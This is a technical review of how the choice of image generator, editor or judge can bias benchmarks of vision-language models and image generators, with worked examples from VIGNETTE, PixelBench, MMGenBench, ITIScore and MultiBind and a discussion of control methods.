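In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the image generator and kept the task the same. VIGNETTE tests vision-language models for social bias with more than 30 million paired pictures assembled from FLUX images. A typical pair shows a man and a woman cooking, and the model must answer a question such as "Who should I hire as a cook?" The researchers record how often a model chooses people of each nationality, religion, age and so on when they are among the options.

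For the rerun, the researchers used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image to generate the people in 100 paired pictures of cooking. They kept the identities, questions and scoring from an earlier sample of 100 pairs made with FLUX. They tested five models: LLaVA-1.6, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-VL2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash.

Raj and colleagues found broadly consistent patterns with the two generators. In both cases, the models rarely chose Chinese or Russian people, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash chose Italians less often than the three open models did. The team judged the similarity from charts of how often the models chose each group. They gave no correlation or other measure of agreement between the generators, although they did calculate average differences when they compared generated pictures with photographs.

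At least one of the paper's examples of a continuing pattern fits poorly. With the FLUX pictures, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash differed in how often they chose Argentinians. With Gemini's pictures, all the models rarely chose Argentinians, so either GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Flash must have changed its choices noticeably.

Such changes could easily be due to chance. A hundred pairs show only 200 people, and VIGNETTE covers more than 150 identities. If the sample included most of those identities, each would have appeared only once or twice, and a single picture with an odd expression or an untidy kitchen could shift the result for a nationality.

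The rerun tested patterns of bias, which suits VIGNETTE's main claim that models favour some groups over others, but it did not test a ranking of models. The hiring questions have no correct answers, so a model cannot score higher on them by being familiar with a generator. Another part of VIGNETTE asks what each person in the picture is doing, which has a correct answer, and LLaVA-1.6 scored highest there on the FLUX pictures. The rerun did not include that part, so it cannot show whether LLaVA-1.6 would keep its lead on pictures from another generator.

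The existing results could still provide a rough check on developer overlap. Of the five models, only Gemini-3-Flash shares a developer with the new generator. Researchers could correlate each model's choices on the FLUX pictures with its choices on the Gemini pictures and see whether Gemini-3-Flash changed more than the others. With only five models, however, Gemini-3-Flash would show the largest change by chance one time in five.

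### From an algorithm's pictures to a model's

In *PixelBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored seven models before and after the source of the pictures changed. In this part of the benchmark, the models received each picture as text rather than as an image, with a list of up to eight colours and a grid of symbols that gave the colour of each pixel. They chose which of ten things the grid showed, so guessing would give 10%.

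PIA, a conventional algorithm that turns photographs into pixel art, produced one set of grids. GPT-6 Astra wrote out the other set itself from photographs. Each set had 300 questions, 100 for each of three grid sizes. The last column of the table shows the odds of a correct answer on Astra's grids divided by the odds on PIA's.

| Model | Developer | PIA's grids (%) | Astra's grids (%) | Change in points | Change in odds |
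|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57.3 | 77.7 | +20.4 | × 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 32.3 | 46.0 | +13.7 | × 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24.0 | 46.7 | +22.7 | × 2.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 18.3 | 36.3 | +18.0 | × 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 16.3 | 27.3 | +11.0 | × 1.9 |
| Seed-2.1 Pro | ByteDance | 13.7 | 18.3 | +4.6 | × 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 10.3 | 14.7 | +4.4 | × 1.5 |

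Every model did better on Astra's grids, and Claude gained more than Astra did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the new grids helped models in general and that Astra did not benefit from recognising its own work.

The difference of differences supports them if Claude is the baseline:

Astra's own-generator advantage = 20.4 − 22.7 = −2.3 points

The result changes sign when the baseline is all five models from other developers. They gained 12.1 points on average, which gives Astra an advantage of 8.3 points. But that average is low largely because ByteDance's and DeepSeek's models could barely read either set of grids. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored no better than guessing on PIA's grids and only slightly better on Astra's. The gains of such models are a poor measure of how much easier the grids have become. Claude and Kimi are more informative baselines, and their odds of a correct answer rose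 about as much as Astra's.

A moderate advantage remains possible. If the 300 answers in each set count as independent, the 95% interval for the comparison with Claude is about −13 to 8 points. The result also varied with grid size, with Astra gaining six points more than Claude on the smallest grids, five fewer on the medium ones and eight fewer on the largest.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model, gained nine points less than Claude. If Astra's grids contained patterns that OpenAI's models share, those patterns did not noticeably help Sol.

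It is less clear why Astra's grids were so much easier for everyone. A program matched grids to their original photographs about equally often for both sources, 48.0% of the time for Astra's and 48.7% for PIA's. Astra's grids scored slightly higher on another measure of likeness, 0.654 against 0.617. Astra may have kept the features that identify an object and left out distracting detail. Language models from different companies may also lay out a recognisable frog or rocket in text in similar ways. The difference of differences could not detect such an advantage, because the advantage would raise Claude's score along with Astra's.

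PixelBench is an indirect guide to ordinary image evaluations because it replaced an algorithm with a model as the generator, and the tested models read symbols where a vision-language model would normally process an image. However, the same model wrote and read the grids, which is the closest possible relation between a generator and an evaluated model. A large and common own-generator advantage would probably show up here.

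### Changes in the rankings

In PixelBench, only two neighbouring models changed places. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second and Claude Opus 5 third on PIA's grids, but on Astra's grids Claude led by 0.7 points, or two questions out of 300. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.96. Developer overlap would predict the opposite change, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are both from OpenAI.

The rankings in MIMO-Bench differ far more. On the multiple-choice questions, the Spearman correlation between the ranking on photographs and the ranking on Gemini's pictures is only about 0.65. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from eighth to first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from seventh to second. Some models with no known link to the generator moved even further. Qwen2.5-VL-72B climbed from joint 13th to third, and GLM-4.5V fell from third to 12th. The changes in rank alone therefore don't set the Gemini models apart,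 but each Gemini model gained more than twice as many points as any other developer's model.

None of these evaluations reports that swapping one image generator for another changed the ranking of vision-language models. This is weak evidence that the rankings are stable, because only VIGNETTE made such a swap on the same task, and it did not rank the models. Researchers also tend to put these checks in appendices, where a changed ranking would be easy to overlook. The swap in *Is This Edit Correct?* involved a ranking of models that edit pictures, not models that answer questions about them.

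## Checks on redrawn, edited and reference images

Some evaluations use an image generator to score answers rather than to make the test pictures. A vision-language model describes a picture, a generator redraws it from the description, and the score is the similarity between the two pictures. The score therefore depends on the generator as well as the description. A model that shares a developer with the generator could benefit, even without having trained on the generator's pictures, by writing descriptions that this generator draws well.

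### How a description can suit a generator

Suppose the original picture shows a kitchen shelf with seven mugs, three of them red. Developer A's model describes it in short phrases, and developer B's model gives the same facts in full sentences. If A trained its image generator on captions made of short phrases, the generator may draw the first description more faithfully. A's model would then score higher, even though both descriptions contain the same facts.

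Developers often train generators on captions written by vision-language models, as the MONET team did. This is the reverse of generator exposure, because the generator learns from the vision-language model's text.

The length of a description can matter as well as its style. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) excludes several recent generators from its benchmark because most of them can process only short prompts, often at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words). A generator with that limit can use all of a 40-word description but less than half of a 200-word one.

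A generator may also add details that the description omitted. If B's model doesn't mention the white tiles behind the shelf, the generator may draw them anyway, because kitchens in its training data often had white tiles. B's model then gets credit for a detail it left out. A model benefits most when it omits what the generator would add. A model and a generator from the same developer could share such associations, especially if the developer built one on the other, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro Image.

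The second-generator control takes less work here than in a test with generated questions, because the researchers only need to send the existing descriptions to another generator. The evaluated models don't run again, so a change in their scores cannot come from a change in their answers.

### MMGenBench step by step

The revised version of *MMGenBench* ranks 68 vision-language models in this way:

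1. The team takes 1,284 pictures from JourneyDB, a collection of generated images. They cover 13 overlapping categories, such as colour, count and text.
2. The evaluated model receives a picture and a fixed instruction to write a description from which a generator could redraw it.
3. An image generator draws a new picture from the description alone. The main results use FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs.
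4. Unicom, a model that represents pictures as lists of numbers, processes the original and the new picture.
5. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, *F* and *F*′. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common:

similarity = (*F* · *F*′) / (‖*F*‖ ‖*F*′‖)

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 0.663, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus with 0.657 and Qwen3-VL-Flash with 0.651. The lowest score was 0.249.

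Redrawing the picture seems to improve the measurement. *MMGenBench* compared its scores with people's votes on 1,000 pairs of results from six models, with nine votes per pair. Its scores agreed with the majority on 900 pairs. A simpler method, which uses CLIP to compare the description directly with the original picture, agreed on 607.

### Wrong and missing facts

The team also tested whether the score responds to individual facts. They wrote four descriptions for each of 150 examples from 137 pictures. One was correct, one changed a single fact, one left that fact out, and one reworded the correct description. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 each redrew the pictures from every description, giving 300 cases (150 per generator).

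The correct description should score higher than the one with the error, and the first two columns of numbers below show how often it did. The last two cover only the 219 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both confirmed that the generator had drawn the stated facts, including the wrong one.

| Changed fact | FLUX, all cases (%) | Stable Diffusion 3.5, all cases (%) | FLUX, confirmed cases (%) | Stable Diffusion 3.5, confirmed cases (%) |
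|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 63.3 | 76.7 | 73.9 | 90.5 |
| Geometry | 73.3 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Position | 73.3 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 89.5 |
| Count | 60.0 | 63.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| Text | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| All | 70.0 | 72.7 | 81.3 | 85.0 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the score is only a weak test of whether a model counted correctly. A model that reports six mugs instead of seven is not penalized if the generator draws seven. The higher figures for confirmed cases suggest that drawing errors hide some mistakes in the descriptions, although these cases may also have been easier.

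The choice of generator may matter. FLUX exposed an error in position in 73.3% of cases and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 60.0%. With only 30 examples for each kind of fact, that is a difference of four cases, which could be due to chance.

Leaving out a fact lowered the average score for every kind of fact, with both generators and both measures of likeness, Unicom and CLIP. So on average the generators did not fill in missing facts well enough to make up for the omissions, though they may have done so in individual cases.

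Rewording a description without changing its facts moved the score by 0.007 on average, which is more than Claude's 0.005 lead over Qwen3-VL-Plus. Random effects of wording largely cancel out over 1,284 pictures, but if Claude's way of writing suited FLUX and raised Claude's score by 0.007 on every picture, that alone would explain Claude's first place.

Length has a larger effect. Four models scored 0.067 to 0.075 higher when the team asked them for descriptions of more than 60 words instead of fewer than 20. Much of this gain is probably deserved, because longer descriptions contain more facts.

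### Ranks with four generators

The 300 cases used descriptions written specifically to test whether the score responds to facts. *MMGenBench* used four generators to redraw pictures from the evaluated models' own descriptions, to test whether the ranking depends on the generator. The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ.

| Generators compared | Spearman | Kendall | Model pairs in opposite orders |
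|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 3.0% |
| FLUX and Lumina | 0.985 | 0.911 | 4.4% |
| Kolors and Lumina | 0.984 | 0.915 | 4.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Lumina | 0.978 | 0.891 | 5.5% |
| FLUX and Kolors | 0.977 | 0.883 | 5.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Kolors | 0.968 | 0.863 | 6.9% |

This is the most direct published evidence that a ranking of vision-language models can hold when the image generator changes. But the correlations probably don't cover all 68 models. If no models are tied, these Kendall values are impossible with 68 models but possible with 55, the number in the benchmark's earlier version. The 13 newer models include all of the top nine, so the order of Claude, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 may never have been tested with a second generator.

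Some of the disagreement comes from random variation in the drawing. The team redrew the pictures for 23 models with five random seeds, which make a generator draw the same prompt differently, and the rankings from different seeds had a correlation of 0.998. Changing the generator therefore seems to matter more than changing the seed, although the two comparisons cover different sets of models.

The ranking also depends on the choice of pictures. The team resampled the 1,284 pictures 10,000 times and calculated a 95% interval for the difference in score between each model and the next one down. For 57 of the 67 differences, the interval included zero. Most neighbouring models could therefore change places if the team used other pictures of the same kind, even if FLUX still drew them. The rank correlations are still high because the scores range from 0.25 to 0.66, and a weak model stays far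 below a strong one whichever generator draws the pictures.

The agreement between FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 provides little evidence about the effect of developer overlap, because neither Black Forest Labs nor Stability AI developed any of the 68 models. It mainly shows that neither generator strongly favours a style of description that the other handles badly. To test whether models do better with their own developer's generator, the team could send the same descriptions to Alibaba's Qwen-Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. If the Qwen models rose only with Qwen-Image and the GPT models only with GPT-Image-1.5, developer overlap would be a likely cause. An advantage of 0.006 would be enough to put Qwen3-VL-Plus ahead of Claude.

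The stability of the rankings also depends on how the researchers measure likeness. *MMGenBench* has a second measure, FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. With FID, the correlation between the rankings from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Kolors fell to 0.796, though the researchers treat FID as exploratory on a set this small.

### ITIScore and the Qwen models

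*ITIScore* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten vision-language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, using Qwen-Image, a generator also developed by Alibaba. Each model wrote a short and a long caption for each of 2,040 photographs, and Qwen-Image redrew the photographs from these captions.

InternVL3.5 processes the redrawn picture together with the original photograph and the caption, and a small added network turns the result into scores for qualities such as fluency and relevance. The team trained that network on people's ratings and left InternVL3.5 unchanged. InternVL3.5 is also one of the ten ranked models, so this evaluation has both developer overlap in the generator and a judge that scores its own captions.

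Before any training, adding the redrawn picture raised agreement with human ratings of relevance for long captions from 40.5 to 50.7 (Kendall's τ multiplied by 100). It made almost no difference for fluency, as expected, because a picture shows nothing about grammar. Any fit between a caption and Qwen-Image should therefore affect relevance scores more than fluency scores.

Fifteen people rated every caption, so one can look for an advantage without a second generator by checking whether ITIScore gives Qwen3-VL a higher score than its human rating would predict. The table compares Qwen3-VL's actual score with the prediction from a straight line fitted to the averages of the eight models other than Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

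| Captions | Human rating | Predicted ITIScore | Actual ITIScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72.0 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| Long | 62.7 | 46.3 | 46.5 |

Qwen3-VL is slightly below the line for short captions and slightly above it for long ones, so it shows no sign of an advantage. However, the team trained the scoring network on people's ratings of captions from these same ten models. The network could have learned to correct for a fit between Qwen3-VL and Qwen-Image, and that correction might not work for a newer Qwen model.

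For long captions, people rated Qwen3-VL at 62.7 on average and InternVL3.5 at 62.5, while ITIScore gave them 46.5 and 46.6. InternVL3.5, which also acts as the judge, therefore moved ahead of Qwen3-VL under ITIScore, but both gaps are too small to mean much. The ranks published in the same table contradict these scores. They place Qwen3-VL fourth with people and third with ITIScore, which could mislead a reader into thinking that Qwen-Image had lifted it by one place.

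When Xu and colleagues replaced Qwen-Image with FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3, the score's agreement with people fell by three to six points on every quality. They conclude that better pictures make the score more accurate. But they published no new ranking of the ten models, so the swap does not show whether Qwen3-VL would keep its place. Rescoring the existing captions with FLUX.1 would show whether it does.

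### Reference images in MultiBind

MultiBind tests image generators, one of which was also used in making the test. Each generator has to recreate a real photograph of two to four people from separate reference pictures of them, an empty background and a long prompt. The benchmark is designed to catch errors such as giving one person another's face.

Google's Nano Banana Pro made most of the reference pictures by turning each person in a photograph into a standing figure with a standard expression. It also removed the people from the backgrounds. Nano Banana Pro is one of the six generators under evaluation, and these references may be easier for it to work from than for the other five.

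To check this, Tian and colleagues remade the references for some of the photographs with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both models are also under evaluation, and the team includes researchers from ByteDance. They kept the same original photographs, prompts, method of matching people and scoring thresholds. The table gives FID (lower is better) and DINO, a measure of likeness (higher is better).

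| Evaluated generator | FID, Nano Banana references | FID, GPT references | FID, Seedream references | DINO, Nano Banana references | DINO, GPT references | DINO, Seedream references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 135.7 | 153.4 | 139.0 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 139.4 | 145.5 | 138.8 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 140.8 | 143.7 | 129.1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
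| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 143.3 | 151.5 | 139.5 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 169.2 | 171.5 | 166.2 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| OmniGen2 | 156.8 | 160.6 | 152.0 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Tian and colleagues reasoned that if such a bias dominated the results, each generator should do consistently better with its own references. Seedream did, but GPT-Image-1.5 had its worst FID with its own references. The team therefore found no systematic advantage and no material unfairness in the benchmark.

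That test is too lenient because it compares raw scores. All six generators had their worst FID with GPT-Image-1.5's references, so those references were harder for all of them. The test also looks for a gain in all three generators, but the fairness of MultiBind depends on whether Nano Banana Pro gains, because it made the published references.

HunyuanImage-3.0, Qwen-Image-Edit and OmniGen2 made none of the references, so they can show how hard each set is. Their average FID was 156.4 with Nano Banana's references and 161.2 with GPT-Image-1.5's. Before rounding, the difference is 4.7 points, which gives:

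Nano Banana Pro's advantage = (153.4 − 135.7) − 4.7 = 13.0 points

The same calculation against Seedream's references gives 7.3 points, for an average of 10.1. The next table shows the results for all three generators, along with the share of people who kept their own face without taking on features of someone else's.

| Generator | Own-reference advantage, FID | DINO | Correct faces (percentage points) |
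|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 10.1 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.3 | 0.00 | −2.1 |

On FID and DINO, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 appear to gain from their own references, and GPT-Image-1.5 does not. The evidence is weak. Matching each generator with its own references gives the best total on both measures, but with only three generators that would happen by chance one time in six on each measure. FID is also unreliable on small sets of images, and Tian and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

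Reference images from GPT-Image-1.5 are a neutral choice for comparing Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro leads Seedream by 5.2 points on FID with Nano Banana's references, but trails by 9.7 and falls to fourth place overall with GPT-Image-1.5's references. Its lead on faces also shrinks, from 24.4 percentage points to 8.8.

MultiBind's broader findings changed less with the choice of references than its ranking of the top models did. Qwen-Image-Edit and OmniGen2 had the two worst FID and DINO scores with every set of references. HunyuanImage-3.0 still tended to lose people's likenesses, and Seedream still tended to blend people's faces. Seedream's rate of blending did vary with the references, from 51% of images with Nano Banana's to 41% with its own and 37% with GPT-Image-1.5's.

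The rerun also did not remove all of Google's involvement. The prompts stayed the same, and they were based on captions by Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Google built Nano Banana Pro. If Gemini's wording suits Nano Banana Pro, that generator would have an advantage with all three sets of references. The team mentions remaking only the pictures of people, so the backgrounds may still have come from Nano Banana Pro.

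### Edited photographs and a single evaluated model

Evaluators also edit photographs to test whether a model's explanation of its own answer is true. If a model says it judged a street residential because of the parked bicycles, an editing model can remove the bicycles. The explanation is doubtful if the answer never changes. These tests are called counterfactual because they show the model a scene that differs from the real one in a single respect.

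Suppose evaluators test only Gemini 2.5 Flash and make every edit twice, once with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and once with FLUX.1 Kontext Max from Black Forest Labs. If Gemini 2.5 Flash changes its answer in 60% of cases with one editor and 58% with the other, the general finding about its explanations does not depend much on the editor.

If the rates are 60% and 45%, the evaluators cannot tell why. Gemini may respond more readily to edits from a related model, or Google's editor may simply remove bicycles more cleanly. In the model of scores used for the second-generator control, where *d* is the effect of each editor on every model and *a* is the own-generator advantage, the difference is:

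60 − 45 = *d*(Google's editor) − *d*(FLUX) + *a*(Gemini)

Results from one evaluated model can't separate the advantage from the difference between the editors. Even equal rates don't prove that the advantage is zero, because a less effective editor from Google could cancel it out. Adding Claude to the test would supply a baseline. If Claude's rate also fell by 15 points with FLUX, the difference between the editors would be the likely explanation.

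An editor may also change more than the evaluators asked for, such as the light on the whole street. To check for this, evaluators can have each editor make an irrelevant change, such as recolouring a distant door. If Gemini's answer changes then too, it is reacting to traces of the editing and not to the missing bicycles.

*Visual Persuasion* (2026) evaluated more models but had the same kind of overlap. Google's Nano Banana edited the pictures, Gemini 3 Flash guided the edits, and nine models made the choices. The basic finding that a model chooses differently after an edit does not need a second editor, because the change is observed directly. A comparison of how easily the nine models are swayed would need one, since edits guided by Gemini may appeal most to models with similar preferences. Any claim about which kinds of edit work best would also need one, because Nano Banana may be better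 at changing the lighting than at rearranging objects. To show whether the editor or the guide mattered, the study would have to be rerun once with a different editor and once with a different guide.

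## What agreement between generators leaves open

Suppose the researchers in the mug-counting evaluation repeat their test with a second generator, and A's model leads B's by four points on both sets of pictures. A's model may be four points better at counting. Or training on pictures from both generators may have raised its score by four points on each set, in which case the two models count equally well.

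A second-generator control measures only how much A's lead changes. If *a*₁ is the advantage of A's model on the first generator's pictures and *a*₂ is its advantage on the second's, then:

change in A's lead = *a*₁ − *a*₂

The result is zero if A's model has no advantage on either set or the same advantage on both. An independent generator should make *a*₂ zero, but evaluators can confirm this only as far as developers disclose their training data.

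### What a stable ranking can hide

Even if A's model never trained on the second generator's pictures, they may resemble pictures it did train on, because the two generators produce similar images. The generators may have trained on the same photographs, or one may have trained on the other's output.

Research on detectors that separate generated pictures from photographs suggests that generators have a lot in common. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on pictures from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It averaged 97.2% across that generator and seven others it had not been trained on, and its lowest score was 85.9%.

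How well such knowledge carries over to other generators depends on the training. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports that CLIP's image encoder, when retrained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, came to rely on traits that other generators' pictures lack. After training on pictures from eight generators, it could tell photographs from the pictures of all eight. Neither detector answered questions about pictures, so familiarity with one generator might not help a vision-language model count the mugs in another generator's pictures.

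A ranking can also stay the same when a model has an advantage too small to change the order. In the earlier worked example, A's model stayed ahead of B's on independent pictures, but its lead fell from six points to two. Readers of many benchmarks can't judge such a change. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

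Scores near the maximum cause a similar problem. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues chose languages with little training data for their translation study because models score almost perfectly on the major languages, which makes bias hard to measure. If every model counts 98% of the mugs correctly, the control can detect almost nothing. Scores near zero cause the same problem, as with the altered animals in VLMBias.

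Agreement between generators on one task may not extend to another. In *Silencer* (2025), seven language models generally did better on tests they had written themselves, but the average bias was 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on the other. Similarly, swapping image generators could affect scores on a sign-reading test even if it leaves scores on a counting test unchanged.

### What a changed ranking does not prove

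If B's model overtakes A's on the second set, the new pictures may be harder in a way that hurts A's model more. For example, if the mugs are smaller, a model that shrinks every picture before processing it will lose more points than one that works at full resolution.

Difficulty can change even with the same generator. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion XL to make a generated counterpart for each photograph in two collections. They measured how well BEIT-3, a model that matches text with images, found the right picture for a caption. When they used one caption as the prompt, BEIT-3's score on the generated pictures differed from its score on the photographs by 10.8 points. When they merged five captions into one prompt, generated several versions and kept the one most like the photograph, the difference was 1.4 points. If a new generator needs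 shorter prompts or gets fewer attempts, that alone could change the scores by several points.

The new pictures may also be less faithful to their prompts. Suppose one model counts correctly 90% of the time and another 60%, and the second generator draws the wrong number of mugs in 20% of its pictures. If the researchers take the correct counts from the prompts, the scores fall to about 72% and 48%, and the lead shrinks from 30 points to 24. If the generator's errors are mostly in pictures of crowded shelves, a model that is especially good at counting on crowded shelves could drop in the ranking.

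A model's score can also fall on the second set of images because the model memorised the first. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained two vision-language models on a public benchmark, MMStar, then used GPT-4o and FLUX to alter the pictures so that a different answer became correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original models and for copies trained on the test items three times over.

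| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on the test | 54.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the test | 99.0 | 56.0 |

The trained copies lost 16 and 43 points on the altered pictures, even though those pictures were easier for the original models. Neither model's developer made FLUX or the original pictures, so developer overlap did not cause the drop. In an ordinary second-generator control, a drop like this could easily be mistaken for a model's advantage on pictures from its own developer's generator.

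Researchers can check for memorisation by using the first generator to make a new set of pictures from new prompts. If A's model also scores lower on that set, it probably memorised the published pictures. If its score falls only with the second generator, memorisation is a poor explanation.

### Exposure or self-preference

A real own-generator advantage can have several causes, and swapping the generator does not distinguish between them. If A's model trained on many pictures from A's generator, its score should drop when the pictures come from elsewhere. Its score will also drop if A's model filters the pictures or judges the answers and favours material from its own developer.

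Changing who filters the pictures and marks the answers helps to show how much of a model's advantage comes from its role as a filter and how much from reading the pictures well. Suppose A's model leads by six points when it filters the pictures, and by four when people filter them and mark the answers against a fixed key. Two of the six points then come from its role as a filter, and four from how well it reads the pictures.

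Xu, Agrawal and colleagues separated the roles of test writer and judge in a similar way. They found an advantage from writing the test and another from judging alone, when people had written the sentences.

They also found a possible reason why writing the test helped a model. Each model's sentences were more like its own sentences on other topics than like other models' sentences. When a model produced garbled, repetitive text, it translated that text better than other models did. An image generator and a vision-language model with a shared origin could be matched in a similar way, even if the vision-language model never trained on the generator's pictures. The four remaining points in the mug example could therefore come from exposure to those pictures or from a shared origin.

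A model can prefer generated pictures without self-preference or training-data contamination. Xu, Deng and colleagues trained a small search model, VSE, only on photographs. When they mixed photographs with generated counterparts, VSE tended to rank the generated ones higher. People did not share this preference. In one collection, they judged the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of cases, the generated picture in 14%, and the two equal in 40%.

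### Photographs and pictures drawn by code

Photographs contain no trace of any generator, so testing on them can reveal an advantage that a model has on both generators' pictures. If A's model leads B's by four points on each generated set but the two models score the same on photographs, the lead may come from familiarity with generated pictures.

Comparing scores on photographs and generated pictures works only if both show similar scenes, which they did not in MIMO-Bench. Xu, Deng and colleagues address this by generating a counterpart for each photograph, and BEIT-3's scores on the two sets were within about three points of each other. However, this method requires someone to find or take suitable photographs, and photographs of some scenes, such as seven mugs of which three are red, are rare.

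Using existing photographs also assumes that the models have not memorised them. *MultivationBench*, which takes its pictures from three existing datasets, checked for contamination by rewording the story text for 100 items from each dataset. The score changed by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper concluded that the risk of contamination was low. But the check changed only the text, so a model that had memorised the pictures could have passed.

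Drawing the pictures with code also avoids image generators. A program can place seven mugs on a shelf, colour three of them red and record the exact answer, so nobody has to count. It can also make new items whenever the old ones leak into training data. Bean and colleagues mention such procedurally generated tasks as a way to keep benchmarks up to date.

This check takes little effort once the program exists, but it assumes that a model that counts simple drawings well also counts realistic mugs well. Overlapping handles, reflections and shadows are hard to program. Code-drawn pictures can therefore help confirm a general finding, as they did in VLMBias, but they are less useful for deciding a close ranking. People or an uninvolved model should write the program, since a model being tested may write code that produces layouts it counts well.

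### More generators and human checks

A third or fourth independent generator makes it less likely that all of them happen to suit A's model. It also shows how much the scores vary between generators when there is no overlap. If A's lead over B is 3, 4 and 5 points with three independent generators and 10 with A's own, the 10-point lead is well outside the range of the others. Each extra generator adds a full set of pictures to generate, check and show to every model.

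The benefit of adding generators depends on how different they are. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with judges. It ranks language models using a panel of other models and gives less weight to judges that disagree with the rest. This weighting kept the results sound when the researchers added six judges that scored at random to four working ones. When they instead added five judges that all made the same error, those five outvoted the four working ones and reversed the ranking. Similarly, five generators trained on the same images may provide little more evidence than one.

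Human verification addresses the separate problem of new pictures that are wrong or unclear. It can be expensive because many pictures fail. After Park and colleagues removed altered items that people could not answer unambiguously, 440 of 765 remained from one benchmark and 478 of 1,500 from the other. At those rates, getting 500 usable pictures would take about 870 to 1,570 attempts, though newer generators may need fewer.

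The checkers also need training. Xu, Deng and colleagues required each of their five checkers, all with master's degrees, to reach a 95% pass rate before starting. Such checks depend on people noticing the errors that matter. A person can confirm that a shelf has seven mugs, but can't tell whether the picture has a texture that A's model has processed many times.

### Leaving out the overlap

The simplest way to protect a ranking is to leave out every model whose developer built the generator. This takes no extra work, and the order of the remaining models does not depend on the size of the own-generator advantage. But it assumes that the remaining models have no hidden exposure to the generator, and it often removes the models that readers most want to compare.

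Under CoEval's less drastic rule, no judge scores a model from its own developer. When Apartsin and Aperstein removed same-developer judges from panels, no ranking changed and no model's score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also measured how much more GPT-4o mini favoured itself over a rival than the other judges did. The difference was 0.04 for medical questions and −0.04 for both legal and drug-interaction questions, so they found no consistent self-preference. With 40 questions per subject and only one model in both roles, the test could have missed a small effect.

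CoEval's rule covers the judges but not the model that writes the questions. The equivalent rule for image generators would be to score no model on pictures from its own developer's generator. In the worked example with three generators, A's model would average 71.5, from 70 on B's pictures and 73 on the independent ones. B's model would average 72.5, from 74 on A's pictures and 71 on the independent ones.

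A's model is two points better on the independent pictures, but B's now comes first because A's pictures are easier and only B's model gets credit for them.

The researchers can correct this with the scores of an uninvolved model, C's. It scored 70 on A's pictures, 64 on B's and 67 on the independent ones, so A's pictures are three points easier than average and B's are three points harder. After adjusting for this, A's model scores 73 on both sets that count towards its result and B's scores 71 on both of its sets, which restores the correct two-point lead. The rule therefore needs at least one uninvolved model, and it assumes that differences in difficulty affect all models equally.

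### Comparing tasks within one benchmark

The comparison of task types in MultivationBench used no image generator and needed no second one. The benchmark has 16,092 questions about why characters in picture stories behave as they do. xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini helped write the test, which may have given an advantage to two of the eight evaluated models, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash, because they belong to the same families.

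Models generated the answer options for the Practical tasks but not for the Definition tasks. In the Definition tasks, the model being tested chooses among standard labels from psychology, such as "Safety" or "Esteem". In the Practical tasks, it chooses among sentences that fit the story, such as one about a woman who picks up her phone out of curiosity.

The two models' overall lead was 5.88 points. Their lead was only 0.77 points larger on the Practical tasks, where having written the sentences could have helped them, than on the Definition tasks (95% interval −0.42 to 1.95). Under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, their lead was 1.99 points smaller on the Practical tasks.

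The developers then used a permutation test to see whether the true grouping stood out. They repeated the calculation for each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, treating each pair as if it had helped to write the benchmark. For 26 of the 28 pairs, including the true one, the difference was at least 0.77 points in one direction or the other, which gives a *p*-value of 0.93.

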